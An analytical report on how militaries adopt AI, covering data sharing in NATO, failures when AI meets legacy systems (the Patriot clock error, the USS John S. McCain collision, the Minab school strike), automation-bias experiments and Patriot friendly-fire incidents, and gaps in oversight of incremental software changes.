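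Data are a large part of NATO's problem. According to the NATO Association of Canada, national systems still work in isolation and European members rely heavily on American-led data infrastructure. CSIS's *Calibrating NATO's Vision of AI-Enabled Decision Support* warns that allies who can't share data may base decisions on old or irrelevant information. NATO members have promised to raise defense and security spending to 5 percent of GDP by 2035, but more money won't necessarily help. The Atlantic Council warns that older platforms could absorb the new funds and leave the alliance fragmented on a larger scale.

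Common technical standards would let different countries' systems work together, but ECFR's *NATO’s digital arsenal* argues that whichever government or company writes them will control how allies operate and upgrade their forces. Britain faces a version of this trade-off. It is setting up an AI and autonomy partnership with the Pentagon to develop systems that both countries can use together, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). Tinline's *UK’s armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch* (2026) argues that American defense technology is the most advanced but that using it weakens sovereignty, and that Britain can develop its own without giving up the alliance.

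Joint uses of military AI can spread only as far as the allies involved can share data, even if each of them has adopted good software at home. An analyst should therefore forecast adoption by an alliance separately from adoption by its members.

### Signs that should change a forecast

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that governments set clear triggers for reassessing their plans. Choosing the triggers in advance makes it harder to explain away bad news. The following triggers would be useful for the Pentagon and its allies.

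| Observable sign | How to revise the forecast |
|---|---|
| Near-daily users grow faster than total users | Bring routine use forward |
| New systems regularly get network authorization in under six months | Bring access forward, especially for new suppliers |
| The Pentagon shows results from the AI projects it was due to demonstrate in July 2026 | Bring forward the uses that worked |
| AI and robotics specialists win promotion at least as often as their peers, and serve in small units | Bring reorganized practice forward |
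| Units retire old procedures, and budgets move from older equipment to the new use | Bring reorganized practice forward |
| Congress rejects the $4.2 billion the Pentagon requested for AI infrastructure | Delay uses that need a lot of classified computing |
| Test offices remain short of staff, or units leave AI systems behind when they deploy | Delay routine use and consider a lower ceiling |
| Allies exchange live data in exercises without retyping it | Bring joint uses forward |

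Actions that require an organization to give something up deserve more weight than announcements. A service that promotes drone specialists to senior command has given them posts that other officers wanted, while a new strategy document may change very little. The cause of a change also matters. If daily use of AI jumps after a war begins, the analyst should first raise the score for incentive, because the military's underlying capacity may not have changed and use may fall again when the war ends.

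## How does AI fail when it is added to older systems?

Software that passed its own tests can still fail once a military connects it to older data, equipment and procedures. Five problems are common. The new component may receive wrong data from the older system, or the old and new parts may rest on different assumptions. Users may push a tool into a role it wasn't built for. An update to one part may change how another behaves. People may also lose the skills or controls they would need if the new part stopped working.

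### Technical debt

Programmers use the term "technical debt" for the extra work that a quick engineering choice creates later. In 1992, Ward Cunningham compared releasing imperfect code to borrowing money, because it brings a benefit now but makes later changes harder until someone rewrites it. Suppose an engineer writes a small program that converts an old supply database into a format that a new AI tool can read. Two years later, someone changes how the database records locations. By then the engineer has moved to another post, and nobody else knows that the converter exists.

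Machine learning adds technical debt that is harder to see. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google pointed out that the learning code is a small part of a working system. Most of the rest collects data, checks it and passes it between programs, and this "glue code" might make up 95 percent of a mature system. Engineers have good tools for tracing which programs call each other, but much poorer ones for tracing what data a model depends on. The paper draws on Google's engineering experience and doesn't measure how often such debt causes failures.

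### Old data in a new tool

A record can be correct when someone makes it and wrong a few years later. If nothing marks its age, a new program will treat it as current, combine it with better information and display the result without showing which parts are old. An analyst who sees only that result is less likely to notice the record's date than one who opens the original file.

Much of the data that American forces would feed to AI is in bad condition. Steckler quotes the manager of an Army AI program who said in 2024 that its data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabeled. The Navy was capturing a tiny percentage of the data its warships produced.

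Faster software also exposes staff to more of the errors already in a database and leaves them less time to catch each one. Suppose 1 percent of the entries in a target database are wrong. Staff who review 100 entries a day will encounter about one wrong entry daily. If they review 1,000, they will encounter about ten, even though the database is no less accurate. With 20 reviewers working eight hours a day in both cases, the time available for each target falls from 96 minutes to less than ten.

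### Parts that assume different things

Designers leave many assumptions unwritten because everyone who uses the equipment knows them. For example, an older radar might report each vehicle's position every ten seconds, and its operators know that the dot on the screen lags behind the vehicle. If a new tracking program treats the latest report as the current position, it can misplace a truck moving at 60 kilometers an hour by up to 167 meters. Both the radar and the program work as their makers intended, so testing them separately wouldn't reveal the problem.

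A machine-learning model also picks up assumptions from its training data, and its developers may not know what those assumptions are. Steckler writes that US marines once got past an AI surveillance camera by posing as trees or hiding in cardboard boxes.

The Pentagon's usual measure of maturity, the technology readiness level, misses this kind of weakness. The scale runs from 1, for an idea whose basic principles scientists have observed, to 9, for a system proven in operation. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) point out that a model could reach level 7, a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. For example, a vision system trained mostly on desert images might struggle in jungle.

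One framework would add five criteria that a system must meet before deployment. Its behavior must match commanders' intentions, test results must justify confidence in it, someone must oversee it throughout its life, its data must suit the mission, and its users must be ready for it. Meeting these criteria could take thousands of simulated missions, whereas older equipment might need only a few test conditions. The framework is still a proposal, so there is no record of whether systems that meet all five criteria fail less often.

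### Tools in the wrong role

Militaries can be tempted to use a tool that does one job well for a related job that has no tool, because the existing tool is already paid for and approved. The original tests may be a poor guide to how well it will do the new job. The US Army reused the Shadow surveillance drone in this way, to fill in for a scout helicopter.

A deadlier failure of this kind occurred in 1991 in the software of the Patriot air defense system, which used no machine learning. Its designers expected the system to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles, and to move every few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf War, American forces used it against much faster Scud ballistic missiles and left it running in one place. On February 25, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers.

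GAO's 1992 investigation traced the failure to the system's clock. The computer counted time in tenths of a second, but its stored value for one tenth was off by about 0.000000095 seconds, and this error added up with each tick. The error hardly mattered over a few hours, but the battery at Dhahran had run for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, so its clock was off by about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometer in that time, so the radar searched the wrong part of the sky. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the failure.

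Language models are easy to stretch in the same way because they will attempt almost any request. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions, depending on the model and the task. When asked about things that don't exist, some invented an answer up to 94 percent of the time. Newer models may do better, but skill at drafting memos is still poor evidence that a model can reliably look up a map reference.

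### Updates that spread

Sculley and colleagues summarized a basic difficulty with machine learning as "changing anything changes everything". The weight a model learns to give each input depends on all the other inputs. If engineers improve one sensor and retrain the model, it may rely more on that sensor and less on the rest, which can change its outputs even when that sensor is irrelevant.

Changing an AI model can affect other programs that use its output, even if their owners don't know about the change. Suppose an image detector gives each object a confidence score, and a separate program alerts a drone crew whenever the score exceeds 0.8. With the original detector, 80 percent of those alerts are correct. Developers then retrain the detector. It finds more vehicles and does better on their own test, but it also gives higher scores to doubtful ones. Although nobody has changed the alert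 program, only 60 percent of its alerts are now correct, and false alerts rise from 200 to 400 in every 1,000.

Fixing a fault can also create a new one. Steckler describes how autonomous vehicles trained on crash data swerved so aggressively that they crashed more often. Browne and Bailey warn that a system that was ready at deployment can become unready through retraining or performance drift.

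The Pentagon's 30-day deadline for fielding new commercial models makes such changes more frequent. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the deadline undermines itself, because operators won't trust a model and will work around it if nobody has had time to learn how it fails.

### Lost fallbacks

When a new tool works well, people practice the old method less. Schools stop teaching the old method, and commanders reassign its equipment and posts. If an enemy then jams the tool, or a supplier withdraws it, few people can do the job without it. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s because ships had GPS. It resumed the lessons in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could interfere with the satellites.

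Even staff who remember the old method may no longer be able to handle the workload with it. Image recognition let American analysts process more than ten times as many targets, and a headquarters that planned around such an increase would lose more than nine tenths of its output if it went back to manual work. Browne and Bailey want each program to have a fallback or a "kill switch", but switching off a faulty system helps only if people know how to work without it.

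### The collision of USS John S. McCain

A collision involving automation, not AI, shows how several of these problems can combine. The destroyer USS John S. McCain entered service in 1994 and later received a new bridge system with touchscreens for steering and thrust (the power to its propellers). At 5:24 a.m. on August 21, 2017, it turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC in the crowded Singapore Strait. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* calls it the US Navy's worst accident in 40 years.

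The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that one sailor, the helmsman, had been controlling both steering and thrust. The captain ordered a second sailor to staff the neighboring station, the lee helm, and the crew tried to transfer control of thrust there. A sailor accidentally transferred steering too. According to the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), this was possible because the crew was using a backup manual mode that removed a safeguard against accidental transfers.

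The helmsman believed the steering had failed, but it had been available from the other station the whole time. The destroyer had needed some right rudder to hold its course, and without that rudder it began turning left, toward the tanker.

The crew's response made the turn worse. The lee helmsman obeyed an order to slow down, but the two throttles weren't linked, so only the port propeller slowed while the starboard one kept pushing. Nobody on the bridge was checking his actions. Sailors at a third control station, in the stern, then briefly turned the rudder farther to port by mistake. Singapore's investigators found that the ships collided within three minutes of the sudden turn, according to Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*. Pressing the console's emergency button would have restored control and probably prevented the collision, according to the NTSB findings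 reproduced by PassageMaker.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the Navy's poor oversight of the ship, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It also found that the touchscreen design made the errors more likely. A sailor can feel a mechanical throttle move and see its position at a glance, and Riviera quotes the agency's warning that touchscreen operators lose this feedback. The ship's written procedures didn't explain how to transfer control between stations. ProPublica journalists who rebuilt the controls as a digital model found that the Navy's manual also didn't fully describe how to divide steering and thrust in backup mode.

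The sailors were also badly prepared. Several had come from another warship with significantly different steering controls, and the lee helmsman was acutely tired. gCaptain reports that the bridge system had operated for years without a major incident because crews found ways to cope with its flaws.

The NTSB made seven recommendations. It told the Navy to keep these bridge systems in computer-assisted modes except in emergencies and to follow an established design standard when it modernizes controls. It also told the Navy to write instructions for transferring steering and linking the throttles, and to require sailors to demonstrate that they can do both. The other recommendations covered rest and radio calls to nearby ships. USNI News reported in August 2019 that the Navy had also decided to put physical throttles back on its destroyers after crews said they preferred them.

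Much of this applies to AI. The steering gear, engines and hydraulics all worked, so testing each separately would have found nothing wrong. But the crew couldn't tell which station had control, and the backup mode had fewer protections than the normal one. An AI system that hands control back to a person in an emergency could cause the same confusion. An AI failure could also be harder to investigate. The touchscreens responded to the same inputs in the same way every time, which let investigators work out exactly what had happened. A machine-learning model can react differently to two images that look alike to a person, and its developer may have replaced it before an investigation begins.

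### The strike on a school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a London group that documents civilian harm, has named 157 people who died, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The school was inside the same walled compound as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The building had once been part of the base but was fenced off and converted into a school more than a decade before the strike, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

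The American government has given no official account of the cause. As of June, it had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the base, according to Airwars. President Trump said that month that he didn't think the United States was responsible. Lawmakers demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold its report until after the November elections. Most of what is publicly known about the cause therefore comes from anonymous officials, although several news organizations have published similar accounts.

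Those officials blame old data. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* describes preliminary findings that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, created the target coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. A US official told AP that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike. That knowledge didn't spread far enough between agencies to reach the people who developed targets. The Decoder, relaying a Los Angeles Times report, describes the two central failures as a missed note and systems that didn't communicate with each other.

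Human checks should have caught the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) explains that a fixed site like this would normally go on a list that Central Command maintains and military lawyers examine. Reviewers would look at it again one or two days before a strike and, if something seemed odd, could ask for software to compare new satellite images with old ones. Albergotti's sources didn't know whether anyone had asked. After a site is listed, analysts may not review it again until planners consider a strike, according to a former official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*.

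Some of the reports also allege that people ignored software warnings. Sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed alerts that the intelligence on Iranian targets was severely out of date, for the sake of "expediency". The alerts were built into the software the Pentagon uses to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Senator Tim Kaine alleged in a letter to Hegseth (2026) that the military had kept revalidating the school as a target, and asked why.

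Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official, also blamed staff cuts at the office where he had worked to prevent civilian harm. He told AP that the cuts had stopped the office's work on updating the no-strike list, which names protected sites such as schools and hospitals, and that people there already knew the list was out of date. It isn't clear that an updated list would have included this school.

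AI's role is still uncertain. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for the campaign. The former official quoted by Reader Supported News said planners can use AI tools, including Claude, to generate target lists from the database in Maven. But this doesn't prove that anyone used AI to select or rank the school. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators were examining whether AI models or other software were to blame, and that Claude doesn't create targets directly. Albergotti's sources attribute the mistake to human analysts and say AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets.

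AI probably didn't create the original error, which people had made years earlier. If planners used AI to draw up the list, it may have carried the error forward, because a program that ranks database entries can't use a note that never reached the database. AI may also have made it easier to approve many targets quickly. But commanders in a hurry could have skipped the warnings without AI, and American forces killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021 after misidentifying their target. An article in Lawfare argues that the real problem is how the Pentagon selects targets, whether or not it uses AI.

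AI might even have prevented the strike. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public information online mentioned the school. Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to miss these signs. That is plausible for a tool that compares images automatically, but much less plausible for one that runs only after a reviewer becomes suspicious.

### Are new designs safer?

These failures would be weak evidence about gradual integration if new designs failed in the same ways. The political scientist Kendrick Kuo shows in *Dangerous Changes* (2022) that bold innovation can also weaken an army. He argues that the danger is greatest when a military's commitments grow while its resources shrink. The military then gambles on a new capability, cutting older ones to pay for it before it has good reason to believe the new one works. In war, it discovers that the new capability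 can't do the job alone and that the enemy can exploit the gaps left by the cuts.

Kuo's main case is the British Army between the world wars, which put great faith in tanks and neglected the infantry and artillery that needed to fight alongside them. In North Africa, British tanks often attacked without enough support and suffered heavily from German anti-tank guns. Kuo chose this case to examine how such a failure could happen, and a single case can't show how common the problem is. British tank forces developed over two decades, and in Kuo's account the harm came from losing older capabilities too early, which a military can do quickly or slowly.

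The early M-16 rifle is a better example of rapid replacement. The US Army sent it to Vietnam in the mid-1960s in place of the heavier M-14. The inventor had designed it around one type of gunpowder, but the Army switched to another that made the rifle fire faster and left more residue. The chamber had no chrome lining to resist corrosion, and many soldiers got no cleaning kits or proper instruction. Rifles jammed in combat, and some soldiers died beside weapons that wouldn't fire. A congressional subcommittee concluded in 1967 that the Army's failure to correct the ammunition problem bordered on criminal negligence. Chrome-lined chambers, a modified mechanism, cleaning kits and better training then made the rifle much more reliable.

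The M-16 was a new design, but some of its problems came from changing one component without retesting the whole system. The table applies the same comparison to AI. Its entries are judgments because no comparable failure rates exist for the two approaches.

| Cause of failure | AI added to an older system | New design or rapid replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | Inherits old records directly | Often imports the same records, or starts with too few |
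| Different assumptions | Likely, because the parts' designers worked years apart | Less likely inside the system, but still possible where it meets other equipment |
| Wrong role | Users stretch a tool that they already have | Designers may misjudge the role from the start |
| Spreading updates | Connections accumulate, often without a record | Engineers can plan connections, but later updates bring the problem back |
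| Lost fallbacks | Skills fade while the old equipment may remain | The old equipment and its experts may disappear together |

Different assumptions and unrecorded connections are the problems most closely tied to gradual integration. A database that still lists a school as a military building would be just as dangerous if a completely new targeting system imported it. Losing fallbacks is probably a greater danger when older systems are replaced quickly.

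### The case for small steps

Adding AI gradually has safety advantages. If a new fault appears after a military changes one component, engineers know where to look first, but if it changes ten at once, the fault could lie in any of them or in how they interact. A trial in one unit also limits the harm, and a military that keeps the old version can go back to it. For example, the Navy could return to physical throttles because it still knew how to build and use them.

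Small steps expose common faults much more reliably than rare ones. If a fault occurs at random once in every 1,000 uses, a trial of 100 uses has only about a 10 percent chance of revealing it. A 95 percent chance would require about 3,000 uses. Faults that depend on unusual conditions are even harder to find. The McCain's control problems became dangerous when the controls were in backup mode, the throttles were unlinked, and a tired crew was steering through heavy traffic. The Patriot's clock error became dangerous only after many hours of continuous operation.

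Small losses in accuracy can also add up to a large decline that tests miss. Suppose testers compare each new version only with the one before it and accept a loss of up to 1 percent in accuracy. After ten updates, the system could have lost almost 10 percent without failing a test. Comparing every version with the original would reveal the decline.

Going back to the old version also becomes harder as other programs and people come to depend on the new part. The Pentagon, for example, needed more than six months to remove Claude. A military that wants to keep that option has to maintain the old version, train people to use it and test the whole system after each change. Funding for this work is easiest to cut when the new tool seems to be working well.

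## When do operators trust military AI too much or too little?

When a military adds AI to an existing system, it usually makes a person responsible for catching the software's mistakes. That person may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This can lead them to follow wrong advice, or to miss a threat because no alarm sounded. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgment.

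How much an operator should trust a machine depends on how often each of them is right. Suppose software classifies aircraft correctly 95 percent of the time, an operator working alone does so 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The operator and the software will disagree in 23 percent of cases, and the software will be right in about 83 percent of those. An operator with no other information should defer to the software, even though this will sometimes replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A single bad outcome therefore doesn't prove automation bias. Skipping an available check or ignoring information that contradicted the machine is better evidence of it.

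### Why people are bad at monitoring machines

"Ironies of Automation" (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, argues that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The operator then has to watch a process that nearly always runs well and take over when it doesn't. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Operators also lose the skills they need to take over when the machine does the routine work. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because people rarely have to step in.

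Very reliable software is harder to monitor. If a program is wrong once in 1,000 cases and an operator handles 50 cases a day, an error appears about every 20 days, and on most days careful checking finds nothing. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

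A civilian air crash shows how hard it can be to take over from an automated system. In 2009, ice on parts of Air France Flight 447 led to inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot shut off. The crew stalled the plane, failed to recognize the stall despite a spoken warning, and crashed into the Atlantic. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (CSET, 2024) that automation had made stalls uncommon and that the crash raised concerns about pilots losing their skills. The cockpit also produced so many alerts at once that the crew struggled to understand what was happening.

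### An experiment with 9,000 people

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a 2022 survey of 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.

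After most answers, participants received advice that supposedly came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training, and randomly varied whether the advice was right. Participants could then change their answer, which they did in 23 percent of the rounds with advice.

People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answer after AI advice. The table shows the estimated chance of switching answers, after allowing for factors such as age, education and country.

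| Background in AI | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (having heard or read about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (quiz answers) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming and using AI) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn attribute this curve to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. The other effects were small. Describing the AI as well tested raised switching by 1.7 percentage points, and harder rounds raised it by 3.5 points. Each additional correct answer during practice lowered it by 1.1 points.

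Switching measures reliance, which isn't always a mistake, because the advice was often right. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing gives up almost no accuracy by taking advice.

Horowitz and Kahn argue that a public sample is suitable because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and there is no reason to expect them to do this differently from civilians. A public sample can reveal general human tendencies, such as a link between reliance and knowledge. But it is a poor guide to how often soldiers make mistakes, because they train on their equipment, work in teams and may die if they are wrong.

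### Do cadets do better?

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against what they saw. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 percent chance of switching to its answer, compared with 18.2 percent for the public sample.

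Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, while the comparison group hardly responded to the description. A military should want operators to respond as the cadets did, because test results are a good reason to trust a system.

Military education may explain the difference, but the study can't establish that because the two groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were mostly male, took the survey three years after the public sample and got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the public. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores, sex, age and background in AI. AI background had no significant effect, so the study doesn't show that teaching cadets about AI made them more careful. The researchers also didn't test for the curve found in the earlier results.

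The findings on algorithm aversion are much weaker. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. If about half of the advice was correct, people would have rejected roughly nine-tenths of the correct advice. The 45 percent figure probably includes people who kept their answer because the AI agreed with it.

Paul Lushenko's surveys of cadets and other members of the US military, which Kahn and colleagues cite, suggest that some respondents trust AI in principle but are conservative about how to use and supervise it. Cadets are not yet officers, and the surveys measured attitudes, which may not predict what an experienced operator does in a crisis.

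These experiments also don't show how soldiers respond to a language model. The experiments gave scripted advice that only chose between friend and enemy, while a language model can also give reasons. Those reasons might expose a mistake or make it more convincing. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that the best designs get users to check the output independently.

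### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot identifies threats but a person must authorize it to fire. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the problem back decades. An engineer told him that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower, busier airspace, where it is easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

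Patriot crews used automatic mode against Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army was confident in it afterward despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. The Army then reduced the training and experience of Patriot crews. Hawley warned about the dangers in a 1992 paper, but officials didn't act on his advice.

In the early hours of March 23, 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer misclassified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The symbol on the battery crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic identification request and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, the crew fired in self-defense and killed both airmen in the jet.

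The British inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found many contributing causes. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery lacked the codes for another identification method, and its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had a limited picture of the airspace. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were based on missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was known to have. The inquiry also blamed training that taught battery crews to fire early and trust the system. If the battery's crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

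In another incident that killed nobody, Patriot mistakenly tracked a US fighter, and the fighter bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a second look before each shot, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. In April, electromagnetic interference created a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready". According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare to fire. But in automatic mode a ready launcher could fire without another order, and one launched a missile. The missile's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the strike killed the pilot. The extra check failed because the officer either didn't know or didn't remember how the check worked with automatic mode.

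An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews in both shootings had done what the Army had trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, considered Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened areas they defended, and none caused damage. But the board found that the identification equipment performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that air defense systems shared too little information. It also criticized the batteries' largely automatic operation, which suited heavy missile attacks better than skies full of friendly aircraft.

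Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft during about 41,000 coalition sorties, so an operator could watch thousands of friendly aircraft pass safely. But those two shootings made up 18 percent of Patriot's engagements, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

The shootings also fit Bainbridge's warning about lost skills. For 12 years, the Army had trained Patriot officers to focus on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had declined, according to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

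### How the Army and Navy use similar automation

The US Navy's Aegis system has automatic functions much like Patriot's, but the Navy has used them differently. The table summarizes Kahn and colleagues' comparison in the CSET study.

| | Army: Patriot | Navy: Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic functions | Can identify a threat and fire unless a person stops it | Can do the same |
| Doctrine | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Favors decisions by people |
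| Identifying a contact | Crews tended to accept the computer's classification | Several sailors work on it, even with automatic functions on |
| Training | Critics said it relied on rote drills | A 1991 manual warns that identification equipment may fail |
| Error | In 2003, crews trusted false classifications | In 1988, a crew missed correct information |

The Navy made a deadlier error on July 3, 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and a year earlier an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, USS Stark. The West Point study calls this an example of algorithm aversion, but the crew may have misread the display under stress rather than decided not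 to trust it.

The comparison shows that a military can choose how much authority to give similar machines. Patriot's computer misclassified what it detected, but people had made automatic mode the default, chosen broad criteria and trained crews to trust the result. Hawley argues that even a system that leaves the final decision to a person is fully automatic in practice if its crew is badly trained.

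CSET's comparison of Patriot batteries and Navy warships can't establish which service's approach is safer, because their missions, crews and communications differ and a handful of accidents is too few to give a reliable error rate. The Navy manual also dates from three years after the Vincennes disaster, so it isn't evidence of how that crew had trained. The manual didn't always encourage restraint, either. It told sailors to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and the contact hadn't identified itself correctly. In December 2024, a month after CSET published its study, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea.

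In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding puts more of the blame for such accidents on how militaries develop software, pointing to the gap between the people who use a system and the contractors who build it. Specialists had written a correction for Patriot's clock error before the 1991 failure, but they gave the correction low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Ding concludes that a better Army culture would not have prevented that failure.

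His argument partly overlaps with that of Hawley, who complains that the Pentagon leaves most serious testing until a design is nearly finished, when operators' experience can no longer change it much. A military's buying practices can therefore affect automation bias long before a crew starts training.

### The warship captain who waited

In 2024, a warship captain put off an AI update while the US Navy was fighting Yemen's Houthi movement, according to one unnamed defense official whom Steckler interviewed. Steckler sees this as evidence that a lack of doctrine and training weakens trust.

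Calling the captain's decision algorithm aversion would require good evidence that the software would have helped, and little is publicly known about the update, its test results or what happened to the ship afterwards. Installing it might have improved the ship's defenses, but it could also have changed how familiar equipment behaved while the crew was under attack. The crew had no instructions for using the AI and no time to practice, so waiting was reasonable. The delay is better evidence that the Navy hadn't prepared its crews than that the captain disliked AI.

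### Training, feedback and stable versions

A military needs organizational capital to help operators judge when to trust AI, including time to train them. Hawley writes that automation often increases the need for training, because operators have to understand a more complex system well enough to know when to intervene. They need practice with difficult and misleading cases as well as routine ones. After the 2003 shootings, the Army changed Patriot training to include similar situations and teach crews to question the computer. But by 2017 it had not made the training much longer, and its personnel system still moved people to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

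Operators also need to find out when the machine was wrong. A staff officer can check an AI summary against the original document, but an analyst may never learn whether the software correctly identified a building that forces struck. Even when feedback exists, someone has to act on it. Patriot had shown warning signs in the 1991 war and in later tests, but the Army was still telling crews to trust the system when it entered the 2003 war.

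Frequent updates make it harder for operators to learn from experience. An operator who checks ten AI outputs a day for four months sees only about 1,200, so a new version may arrive before the old one's rarer errors have appeared. Browne and Bailey therefore include version control among the conditions for fielding military AI, along with training that helps users avoid trusting it too much or too little.

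Boeing's 737 Max shows what can happen when software changes faster than its users' understanding of it. Boeing added a program to help keep the plane stable but didn't explain it well to pilots. Two planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. US investigators found that the pilots didn't react to the program's errors as Boeing had assumed. Poor preparation for new controls also contributed to the collision of USS John S. McCain.

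Rapid distribution of AI can create the same problem on a larger scale, because people get access to a model long before they learn where it tends to fail. Many of GenAI.mil's new users had probably used AI only a little before. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people with moderate exposure relied on AI most, although the differences were small and the task, identifying aircraft, is unlike office work.

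Some organizations manage dangerous, complex equipment reliably. Hawley's examples include air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks, where people stay alert to small signs of trouble even when everything seems to be working. Several had to build a culture that often put them at odds with the larger institution around them. In 2017, 14 years after the shootings, Hawley judged that the Army's Patriot units still had not reached that standard.

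## Where does oversight fall behind gradual adoption?

Most military reviews start when someone proposes a new system or a change large enough to need approval. A force that adopts AI in small steps may go years without proposing either. By the time the software affects whom the force attacks, reviewers may have examined each part without ever reviewing the system as a whole.

### How small changes escape review

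Senior officials can't examine every software patch, so upgrades below a certain size don't trigger a review. But several of these small upgrades can together produce a tool that would have needed approval if the military had bought it all at once.

Oversight also falls behind when different offices approve different parts of a system. Suppose a targeting system combines a detector, an intelligence database and a program that calculates coordinates, and each meets a standard of being right 90 percent of the time. If their errors are unrelated and any one error spoils the result, the whole system is right only about 73 percent of the time. The military would then have a system that falls below the standard, although no office approved one with that accuracy.

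Models also change after testing, so the approval on file may apply to software that no longer exists.

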